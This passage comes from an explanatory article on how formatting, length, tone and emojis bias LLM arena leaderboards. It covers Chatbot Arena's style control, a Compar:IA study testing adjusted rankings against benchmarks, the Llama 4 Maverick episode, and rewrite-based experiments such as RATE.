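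Adjusting for markdown raised o3 from 9th to 5th. o4-mini's score also rose, but not enough to change its rank. With all three adjustments o3 was 9th again, because adjusting for loading time and for length each lowered it, offsetting the gain from markdown. Its rank is therefore the same in the first and last columns of the table, even though each adjustment affected it.

The case for adjusting is stronger here than for most formatting. The missing markdown came at least partly from how Scale AI called the models, and an instruction might have changed it, so it is weak evidence of what the models can do. The adjustment is still only an estimate, because it applies the average association between markdown and votes across all models, which may be wrong for two models whose answers often had no formatting. Scale AI acknowledges that the formatting problem may still distort its results and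 plans to study it further. A more direct fix would be to ask every model for markdown where appropriate and collect new votes.

### Who wrote the earlier turns

Showdown's in-flow indicator accounts for a problem that arises only in longer conversations. One model continues its own conversation with the user, while its opponent joins partway through. The first model may have an advantage because the earlier turns suit its style, or because the user chose it in the first place.

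Chatbot Arena had a similar problem after 27 May 2025, when it launched an interface that let people continue a conversation after voting. Each further message goes to a newly drawn pair of models, and both receive the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation. After a vote of "tie" or "both bad", each model instead receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen.

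In July 2025 the company, then called LMArena, released 140,000 conversations and analysed the effect. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes under the new interface were the first in their conversation. Including the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model, notably lowered those of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

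LMArena then looked at which model had written the previous answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less between the first and second votes when that answer came from another Gemini model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined even less. LMArena took this as a sign that Gemini models perform better when most of the conversation so far is Gemini's own output. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed. ChatGPT-4o-latest barely changed in later rounds, while o3 and o4-mini declined, and restricting the context to the same family helped only sometimes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in later rounds than in the first, and LMArena suggested that this reflects strength in long conversations.

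The Gemini result might also reflect users' tastes. The restricted sample contains only conversations in which a Gemini answer had just won, and users who voted for that answer may like how Gemini writes. They would then be more likely than average to choose Gemini again, even if the earlier turn had no effect on the quality of the new answer. Continuing each conversation from one of the two previous answers, chosen at random instead of by the user's vote, would separate the two explanations.

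Either way, votes from later rounds measure something slightly different from first-round votes. In ordinary use, a model usually continues a conversation that it started. Continuing one that another company's model started is a real skill, but a ranking that includes it will put some models lower than their usual users would.

In 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May, it announced that votes from these battles would count towards the leaderboards and that it had found two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

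The first term, is_direct_battle, applies only to these battles and acts like the slot intercept in the previous section, so it should change the ranking very little if Arena assigns the sides at random. The second term, same_org_indicator, can affect the ranking more. People choose which model they chat with, so if a company's models are popular in one-to-one chat, they would get the advantage more often than other models. Drawing the two contestants at random does not prevent this. Some of the advantage may be genuine preference, since a person who picked a company's model probably likes something about it.

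### Arena's adjustment in 2026

Style control began as an optional view and is now the default on the text leaderboard, with the unadjusted ranking on a separate page. Arena's documentation does not date the switch but does narrow down when it happened. LMArena's May 2025 site relaunch presented style control as a feature and did not call it the default. On 26 August 2025, LMArena announced that the leaderboard for models with web search would be "defaulting" to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, an exception that makes sense only if style control was already the default elsewhere. Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that the changelog covers all changes to the method from July 2025 onwards. The changelog has no entry for the switch, so the switch probably happened before July.

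Arena made an exception for search because it had noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it wanted to study this before adjusting. A coefficient estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another. LMArena did find the coefficients fairly stable over time in data from April to July 2025. Arena has since added an adjusted version of the search leaderboard. It now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but only one version of each of its web development, image and video rankings.

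The style covariates still appear to be the ones from 2024. LMArena's July 2025 data release includes token and markdown counts "for style control", and the changelog records no change to them since. Arena said in April 2025 that it would soon add tone and emojis to all categories, but the changelog doesn't show that either was added to the default ranking. The only logged additions are the two terms from May 2026, which apply to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. Loading time is not among the covariates.

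## A French government arena tests whether adjustment improves a ranking

LMSYS had only its users' impressions to check its adjusted ranking against. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues fitted a broader version of the same regression to votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French culture ministry and the state's digital affairs directorate. They then checked whether the adjusted rankings agreed with outside measures of ability better than the raw ranking did.

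### The votes and the text behind them

Voting on Compar:IA works much as it does on Chatbot Arena, and visitors can send several messages before choosing. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's audience as general. Visitors don't need an account, schools and universities use the site widely, and science, technology and education together make up about a third of prompts. Zilinskas and colleagues took the French conversations from a July 2026 data release and dropped ties, which left 137,293 decisive votes. They ranked the 116 models that had at least 100 battles.

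In 11% of these conversations, the user kept talking after the vote, so the stored record includes answers the voter had not yet seen. The researchers therefore joined only the messages each model had sent before the vote. They also removed marked blocks of hidden reasoning, which the release sometimes stores with the answer, because these would have made a model that reasons at length but answers briefly look wordy.

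They measured three families of features in this text:

- formatting, meaning counts of bold passages, headers, list items, code blocks and emojis
- length in tokens
- language, which covers readability formulas, sentence length and vocabulary variety

The regression uses the plain difference in each feature between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation across battles. LMSYS used proportional differences, so the two sets of coefficients are not comparable. The percentages below show how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer.

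### Three estimates for bold text

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Between two equally strong models, using one standard deviation more bold is equivalent to 42, 30 or 18 rating points, depending on the column. The last column uses 127,092 battles instead of 137,113, mainly because some answers lacked a language measure. On that smaller sample, the formatting-only estimate for bold is +20.4%, compared with +11.0% in the last column, so the lost battles do not explain the fall.

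The estimates shrink because the features are correlated. Suppose that every answer with one standard deviation more bold also had one standard deviation more headers, and that such answers gained 0.25 in log-odds. Attributing all of the gain to bold, all of it to headers, or half to each would predict the votes equally well. The correlation is weaker in real answers, but the regression can estimate the split only from answers that have a lot of bold and few headers, or the reverse. Each additional covariate that is correlated with bold leaves fewer answers for separating the effect of bold from the others.

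None of the three figures therefore isolates the effect of putting more words in bold. The 27.0% includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies bold text. The 11.0% comes closer because it compares answers that match on the other measured features, but it still includes the effects of anything unmeasured, such as whether the answer was correct.

Controlling for which model wrote the answer matters as much as controlling for the other covariates. Without the model terms, the estimate for bold would be +29.1% even with every feature included, because the models that voters like also tend to use more bold.

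When correcting a ranking, the total effect of correlated features matters more than how the credit is split among them. A model that uses bold and headers in the usual proportion loses about the same number of points whichever feature gets the credit. The split matters for models that use these features in unusual proportions, and for anyone who wants to say which feature wins votes. It can be unstable, as the two voting rounds in *RSI Arena* show. Huang and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.22 for bold in the first round and −0.01 in the second, while the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. Correlated covariates are probably only part of the explanation, because the models changed between rounds and each fit used only about a thousand votes.

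A single coefficient also averages over very different requests. In separate fits for each subject, the estimate for bold text on Compar:IA ranged from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, though the smaller subjects have wide intervals. Code blocks were associated with winning on coding requests (+13.1%) and losing on writing requests (−6.1%), which may be why their overall estimate is near zero. The breakdown is rough because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with keyword rules that left about a third in "other", but it still counts against the method's assumption that a feature affects every vote equally.

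### Vocabulary variety

The simplest measure of vocabulary variety is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words such as *le* and *de* repeat and new words become rarer. A long answer therefore scores lower than a short one by the same writer.

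In the full regression, the plain ratio has a coefficient of −26.3%. This more likely reflects the effect of length than a dislike of varied vocabulary among voters. The regression has a separate length term, but that term is linear, so the ratio can absorb any nonlinear part of the length effect.

The moving-average type-token ratio avoids most of this problem. It is the average of the ratios for every run of 50 consecutive words in the answer. Because every run is the same length, long answers no longer score lower automatically. On Compar:IA, the rank correlation between this measure and length was only 0.05. The measure's coefficient is +16.8% (95% interval 14.9% to 18.9%), larger than the coefficient for bold.

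The association persisted when the researchers removed French function words (+11.7%) or capitalised words (+13.3%), the latter a rough way to exclude names. It was much stronger among longer answers (+16.5%) than among shorter ones (+4.5%). Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling the measure "richness" because technical and topic-specific words also raise it. An answer about a rent dispute that names the deadline, the form and the court will score higher on this measure than one that repeats general advice, and it will usually be more helpful. Adjusting for vocabulary variety therefore seems more likely to remove differences in substance than adjusting for bold text.

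### Bold text in longer conversations

About 11% of the votes came after the user had sent two or more messages. In the formatting-only regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in single-turn battles but only 7.4% higher odds in longer ones. When the regression included length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The association with vocabulary variety differed much less, at 16.2% in single-turn battles and 13.7% in longer ones, and that difference was not statistically significant.

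One reading is that bold text helps voters most when they have little else to judge by. By the third message, a voter has also seen how each model handles corrections and remembers context. Zilinskas and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and connect it to educational research on signalling, the use of headings and emphasis to point readers to what matters.

The comparison cannot show that longer conversations make people discount formatting, because users chose whether to continue. Those who did may have had harder problems or been unhappy with the first answers. The way bold is counted may also contribute. The researchers add up bold passages over all visible turns, so a given total difference means a smaller difference per answer in a long conversation. Length is summed the same way, however, and its coefficient fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%. A randomised trial of formatting could test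 the hypothesis by checking whether removing bold changes more votes in single-turn battles than in longer ones.

### How far the ranking moved

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th, Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment also included length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell the most, by 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose the most, by 43.

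These moves look large partly because the models' scores are close together. In the ranking for 16 June 2026 in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, the models from 10th to 25th place were within 21 points of one another. If the 10th model lost 18 points, the value of one standard deviation of bold in the full regression, it would drop to 21st, assuming no other model moved. The same page gives most models in the middle of the table a margin of ten or more places in either direction. The presentation features also add little when predicting individual votes. The formatting regression picks the winner in 63.5% of battles, and the full regression in 64.2%.

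Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own adjustment for length and formatting by default, and visitors can switch it off. On 27 July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Anyone who already believed that GPT-5.3 was the better model will find the adjusted list more sensible. Zilinskas and colleagues call this face validity and do not count it as a test, because the belief comes from other evaluations. The adjusted list also kept some oddities, such as Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranking above its much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

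### Agreement with seven benchmarks

For an independent test, the researchers used benchmarks that do not rely on arena votes, mainly the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index combines coding, maths, agentic, knowledge and writing benchmarks using item-response theory. This method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so models that took different tests can share one scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that combining so many tests makes the score harder to interpret.

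The other six benchmarks cover narrower skills:

- GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.
- FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems.
- LiveBench has regularly renewed questions with known answers.
- ARC-AGI-2 has visual puzzles.
- SciCode tests scientific programming.
- Aider Polyglot tests code editing.

For each benchmark, the researchers found the model versions that also appeared on Compar:IA and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the benchmark and Compar:IA rankings. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers used the same matched models for three versions of the Compar:IA ranking: raw, adjusted for formatting, and adjusted for all three families of features. If adjustment removes a bias that hides ability, the correlation should rise.

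| Benchmark | Matched models | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Change from formatting adjustment (95% interval) | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.014 (−0.079 to +0.054) | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.011 (−0.063 to +0.035) | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.142 (−0.485 to +0.097) | 0.358 |
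| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.049 (−0.367 to +0.209) | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.014 (−0.149 to +0.073) | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.036 (−0.314 to +0.199) | 0.539 |

The correlation with each of the seven benchmarks fell slightly after the formatting adjustment, but every interval includes zero. Full adjustment lowered six of the seven correlations, most of them by more than the formatting adjustment did, and every interval again includes zero.

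### What a few dozen models can show

The differences are small enough that a single model with an odd benchmark score could produce either one. If two rankings of 38 models agreed perfectly, moving one model eleven places in one of them would lower the correlation by about 0.014, which is the whole change for the Epoch index. With ten models, moving one of them two places would lower it by 0.036, the whole change for Aider Polyglot.

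The intervals come from a bootstrap. The researchers drew a new set of models at random from the matched ones, allowing repeats, recalculated the change in correlation, and did this 10,000 times. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For the Epoch index, it runs from a loss of 0.079 to a gain of 0.054, so a large improvement among these 38 models is unlikely but a small one is quite possible. The interval for GPQA Diamond is similar. Those for LiveBench, ARC-AGI-2 and Aider Polyglot are too wide to conclude much from.

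The seven falls out of seven are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than seven heads in a row from a fair coin, which would happen less than 1% of the time. All the comparisons use the same two Compar:IA rankings, many of the same models appear in several of them, and the Epoch index itself combines benchmarks. A single model that the adjustment misplaces can therefore count against the adjustment several times.

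The 38 models in the comparison with the Epoch index also exclude GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the cases that people most want to settle. The main test therefore can't show whether the large changes in their positions on the public leaderboard were justified.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, examined how much such comparisons depend on the choice of models. With only a few models, the correlation between two benchmarks varied widely across selections, with a standard deviation approaching 0.25. Agreement was also lower among models of similar strength than across a wide range. They recommend using at least ten models and preferably more. Zilinskas and colleagues required at least ten, but four of their seven comparisons have only 10 to 13. Testing every version of the ranking on the same models removes some of the noise, because a model that is hard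 to place affects every version, but it does not make ten models representative of the full 116.

*RSI Arena* reports a second, smaller test. In its first round, the ratings of ten models correlated with their benchmark progress at 0.73 before the style adjustment and 0.72 after it, a difference about as large as two neighbouring models swapping places would produce. In the second round, the adjustment raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.30. But Huang and colleagues calculate that with ten models a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from zero, and both second-round figures are well below that.

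### Why capability benchmarks are an imperfect yardstick

Even with hundreds of matched models, a fall in correlation would be hard to interpret. Formatting may be partly a mediator, in which case the adjustment removed real quality. But the correlation could also fall if formatting did nothing for the reader. Suppose that newer models are more capable and use more bold text, and that voters like bold text even when it doesn't help them. The bonus for bold then raises the ratings of newer models, which also score higher on benchmarks. Removing that bonus makes the ranking fairer but lowers its correlation with the benchmark scores. This is a real possibility on Compar:IA, where models with higher raw ratings format more (the correlation is 0.60).

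The benchmarks and the votes also measure different things. compar:IA says its ranking records users' subjective preferences, not factual accuracy or technical performance. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter may care about tone, clarity and natural French, which a mathematics benchmark does not test. An adjustment could make the ranking a better guide to those qualities without making it agree more closely with FrontierMath results.

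The Epoch index scores Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro well above its Gemini 2.5 Flash, 155 to 140, but Compar:IA's public leaderboard ranked Flash higher both with and without its adjustment. Either voters saw little of Pro's extra ability in everyday prompts, or they disliked something about its answers that the covariates do not capture.

Other comparisons have found the same partial agreement. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) sorted benchmark results into eight underlying skills. The average across those skills correlated with Chatbot Arena's ranking at 0.73 for 13 models, but graduate-level reasoning alone was only weakly related to the ranking. *LiveBench* (2024) reports broadly similar trends on its own tests and on Chatbot Arena, though some models were noticeably stronger on one than the other.

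In *RSI Arena*, the benchmark that best matched the raw human ratings was WildBench, which is close to ordinary chat and uses a model judge to grade answers to chat prompts. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.95, against 0.10 for a mathematics competition. WildBench may still be a flawed yardstick, because a model judge may favor long and heavily formatted answers for the same reasons that people do. The close agreement would then partly reflect a shared bias. Benchmarks with answer keys avoid that bias but test a narrower set of skills.

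Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with four versions of LMArena's, which are also based on human votes. The formatting adjustment raised the correlation in all four cases, including from 0.792 to 0.800 with LMArena's raw overall ranking and from 0.701 to 0.773 with its style-controlled French ranking. The intervals for all four increases again include zero. The only clear result in either set of comparisons is that full adjustment lowered the correlation with LMArena's raw overall ranking by 0.082 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.162). One plausible reason is that voters on both sites value something the language features capture, such as specific vocabulary.

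Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings and state what the adjustment removes, because there is no evidence that either ranking is more accurate. Readers can then see from the gap between a model's two positions how much its place depends on the measured features of presentation. The researchers also call for randomised formatting trials like those LMSYS promised.

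## Cheerful tone and emojis after Llama 4 Maverick

None of the adjustments described so far includes tone. Tone became a public issue in April 2025, when Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, cited a score of 1417 from LMArena, the company that then ran Chatbot Arena. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version", which, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the released model soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the arena.

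On 8 April, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and said it would add the released version to the arena. In the same statement, quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies. Meta replied that it had been exploring chat optimisation and had never hidden the model's experimental status. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

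The released version soon appeared on the leaderboard. It was in 32nd place, according to an 11 April social media post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in the published battles. But the experimental version only fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and markdown. The remaining gap of 27 places between it and the released version could come from its tone, its emojis or better conversation. Comparing the two versions can't separate these causes, because Meta may have changed many things at once.

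### Adding tone and emojis to the regression

The same month, Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduced "sentiment control" in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. It adds the number of emojis in each answer and a label for the answer's tone to LMArena's style-control regression. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign one of five tone labels in each conversation. "Very positive" means extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "neutral" means calm and factual, and "very negative" covers anger, sarcasm and strong dismissiveness. They instructed Gemini to classify only how the chatbot wrote, ignoring the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter.

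Chen and colleagues fitted the regression with all the covariates, and again without length and markdown:

| Covariate | All covariates | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
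| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Each answer has exactly one tone label, so the difference between two labels' coefficients matters more than either coefficient alone. With all covariates included, the coefficient for very positive is 0.0543 higher than the one for neutral. Taken at face value, this gives a very positive answer a 51.4% chance of beating an equally strong neutral one, a lead of about nine rating points. Without the length and markdown covariates, the difference grows to 0.0882, or 15 points, because cheerful answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

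Chen and colleagues also calculated how often answers with one label beat answers with another, without adjusting for anything. Each cell shows how often the tone in the row beat the tone in the column:

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
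| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which would be a lead of 98 points, about ten times the regression's estimate. Units may explain part of the discrepancy. If Chen and colleagues divided each covariate by its standard deviation, a coefficient understates the effect of switching an answer's label from neutral to very positive. In that case, if 10% of answers were very positive and 40% were neutral, the regression's estimate of the effect would be about 18 points, still far below 98.

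Most of the 64% therefore seems to come from other differences between the answers, including which models wrote them. If strong models are also the cheerful ones, cheerful answers will win often even if voters don't care about tone. The regression accounts for model strength, so its figure is the better estimate of tone's effect. But it doesn't account for the possibility that a model is more cheerful when its answer is better, which Chen and colleagues name as a possible confounder.

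Sentiment control lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7, which writes in a more subdued style.

### Why the emoji coefficient is close to zero

Emojis drew much of the public complaint about Maverick, yet their coefficient is equivalent to less than one rating point, and it is negative.

The tone label may have absorbed the effect of emojis. The text Gemini labeled included the emojis, and an answer full of them looks enthusiastic, so the regression may attribute votes to a "very positive" tone when they were due to emojis. Testing this would require a fit with emojis but without tone, and both of the fits Chen and colleagues published include tone. Zilinskas and colleagues found a small positive association between emojis and winning in their Compar:IA regression, which had no tone label. That is consistent with the explanation, but Compar:IA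 is a French site with different voters and newer models.

Older data from Chatbot Arena suggest instead that voters were indifferent to emojis. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the winning and losing answers in 49,865 Arena battles. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of winning answers and 15.8% of losing ones, and an affirmative tone appeared in 7.3% of winning answers and 6.5% of losing ones. The paper found no such preference for emojis. This comparison did not control for tone, so a tone variable could not have absorbed an emoji effect, and the result therefore counts against the first explanation. However, the paper did not adjust for which model wrote each answer, and its data predate Maverick.

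LMArena's emoji measure could also hide an effect. If Chen and colleagues used the proportional difference from LMArena's earlier style control, the measure has the same value for one emoji as for twenty when the other answer has none. The coefficient would then mostly reflect light use and be weak evidence about a model that puts emojis in every paragraph. Refitting with plain counts would show whether this matters.

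If people like emojis in a birthday message but dislike them in a reply about a tax bill, the opposite reactions may also cancel out, as may have happened with code blocks on Compar:IA.

On present evidence, emojis alone probably won Maverick few votes. Its long answers are a more likely reason for its votes, since length has by far the largest coefficient, and its cheerful tone may have helped a little. Readers of the published battles may have focused on the emojis because they were the easiest difference to see.

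The near-zero coefficient from Chatbot Arena applies only to human voters, so an evaluator who uses a model judge can't rely on it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that were identical except for emojis, the versions with emojis won 86.75% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

### Problems with a tone label assigned by a model

Emoji counts are easy to verify, but tone labels depend on the judgement of the model that assigns them. Chen and colleagues do not report checking Gemini's labels against those of human readers.

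The sample answers in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* show how tone and substance can be confused. The "very negative" example answers a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It says that this never happened, that nobody can transport a country, and that "the question is nonsense". The last remark is blunt, but the answer is correct and hardly angry or sarcastic. If Gemini often labels answers negative when they correct a user's mistake, the tone covariate partly measures willingness to correct people, and adjusting for it would change the score of a model that is more willing than others to correct them.

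The "negative" example has the opposite problem. The answer states that the question contains an unnecessary detail and then gets a simple riddle wrong, concluding that a girl whose three brothers each have two sisters has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected this answer may have been reacting to the mistake, the tone or both. If negative answers are wrong more often than others, the coefficient for "negative" includes a penalty for errors, and the adjustment removes some of that penalty.

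The effect of random labelling errors is easier to predict. They shrink the estimated effect of tone, which leaves part of the tone bonus in the model's score. For example, if half of all answers are cheerful, half are neutral, and the labeller mistakes one for the other a fifth of the time, a true effect of 0.10 in log-odds would appear as about 0.06.

Errors that depend on the model are worse. Google's own models compete on the leaderboard, and if Gemini labeled their usual tone as neutral, the adjustment would correct for tone in other companies' models but not in Google's. Nothing published suggests that this happened, but a sample of human labels for each company's models could rule it out. Also, once Google retires this version of Gemini, nobody can label new votes in exactly the same way.

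Gemini also assigned only one label to each conversation. A chatbot might greet the user warmly but become curt when the user objects to an answer. The one label covers both tones, although the voter may have been reacting mainly to the last reply.

Sometimes the user asks for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me". Harshness is part of the substance of a good answer to such a prompt, and a cheerful refusal is a worse answer. The coefficient for "very negative" is probably near zero because it averages these wins with losses by answers that were rude without being asked. The right tone depends on the prompt for the other labels too, since a very positive reply suits a wedding toast but not a question about a relative's death.

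The labeller could read the prompt separately and record any tone the user asked for. The regression could then estimate the effect of unrequested cheerfulness. However, the label would still combine several traits. The sample "very positive" answer has an enthusiastic tone, uses many emojis, and opens by praising the user's question.

### Choosing among private variants

A developer that privately tests many variants and releases the highest-scoring one doesn't need to know which features voters like. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 launch. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models also compete on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

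Picking the best of many scores helps a developer in two ways. First, with a limited number of votes, some variants will score higher than they deserve by luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with widely overlapping intervals. Second, voters actually prefer some variants to others. Two versions of a larger model, both of which had been candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them, though chance could also explain some of that gap.

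How much a developer gains from testing several variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that these figures depend on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive. It adds that every developer is allowed to test variants and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

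New votes remove the benefit of luck but not a preference for a style. If one variant wins because it is more cheerful, new voters will probably like it for the same reason, and its advantage will last. Suppose 27 variants are equally good in substance, but their styles give their scores a standard deviation of 15 points. The most popular would on average score about 30 points above the typical variant, however many votes came in. LMArena says that any sizeable gain must come from substantial improvements to the model, which is true only if everything voters like counts as an improvement. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private variants, so the size of this effect in Maverick's case is unknown.

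### What Arena changed

Arena's rules now address mismatches like the one between Meta's two versions. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets a developer list a model shortly before its public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can re-evaluate it. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until it collects enough votes after the release.

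Developers can still test several private variants and release the most cheerful one. Under the version of the policy dated 30 April 2026, Arena also let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation), which can set the model's tone. The current text no longer mentions this option.

Arena does not appear to use sentiment control. Its changelog does not list it, and its published leaderboard data include no version with it. Arena could have added it quietly before the changelog began, but its later documentation does not indicate this. Arena has published its ranking code, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* explains that the code accepts extra covariates, so outside researchers could run the adjustment themselves if they had the text of the answers and a way to label its tone.

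## Experiments that rewrite an answer to change one feature

A regression on Arena votes can adjust only for measured differences between answers. An experiment can avoid most unmeasured differences by starting from a single answer and changing one feature, such as its tone.

Rewriting an answer to change one feature produces a counterfactual pair, two versions of the answer that differ only in that feature. In the passport example from the first section, a researcher could keep the documents, fee and waiting time the same and add headings to one copy. Both copies answer the same question and come from the same model, so neither the prompt nor the model's strength can explain why a judge prefers one of them. If the researcher also balances the order of the copies, only the headings can explain the preference.

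LMSYS promised an experiment along these lines with human voters. Several groups have run one with model judges and reward models, which costs very little. The pairs are hard to make. A short program can strip the markdown codes from an answer without changing a word, but it can't do the same for tone or jargon. Researchers therefore ask a language model to rewrite the answer, and the model usually changes other things as well. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses such pairs to train reward models, calls ideal counterfactuals of text "intractable" and uses approximations instead.

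### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a correction for these unwanted changes. They told their rewriter, GPT-4o, to change only the feature they were studying, but it nearly always fixed typos too. Comparing an original that contains typos with its rewrite therefore measures the effect of the typos along with the effect of the feature.

Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, compares two rewrites instead:

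1. Label each answer as having the feature or lacking it.
2. Ask a language model to reverse the feature and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to reverse the feature again, starting from the rewrite.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over all the answers.

Let R be the reward model's score, y the original answer, and Re(y, 1) or Re(y, 0) a rewrite with or without the feature. If the original has the feature, the difference is:

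R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If the original lacks it, the difference is:

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The original answer's score appears in neither formula. The average over all answers estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much the score would change if the feature were added and everything else stayed the same. Averaging the two groups separately can show whether the effect differs between them. For example, a reward model might penalise a long guide heavily for losing its headings but not reward a two-line answer for gaining them.

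Two film reviews from the paper show the arithmetic. The feature is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to any judge. Reber and colleagues created a false association by putting typos into 30% of the words, but only in reviews that start with a vowel.

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
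| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

The first review opened with "It wsa great", which became "Great" and then "It was great". Its score rose by two points when GPT-4o corrected the spelling in the first rewrite. Comparing the original with only that rewrite would make the rise look like a two-point penalty for starting with a vowel. The second rewrite starts with a vowel again but keeps the corrected spelling, and it scores the same as the first. In the other review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" and then "My ex-girlfriend". Adding "ex-" changed the meaning, but it appears in both rewrites, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

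The naive estimate, which uses no rewrites, is the average score of originals with the feature minus the average score of originals without it. For these two reviews, it is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, which is further from zero than either alternative.

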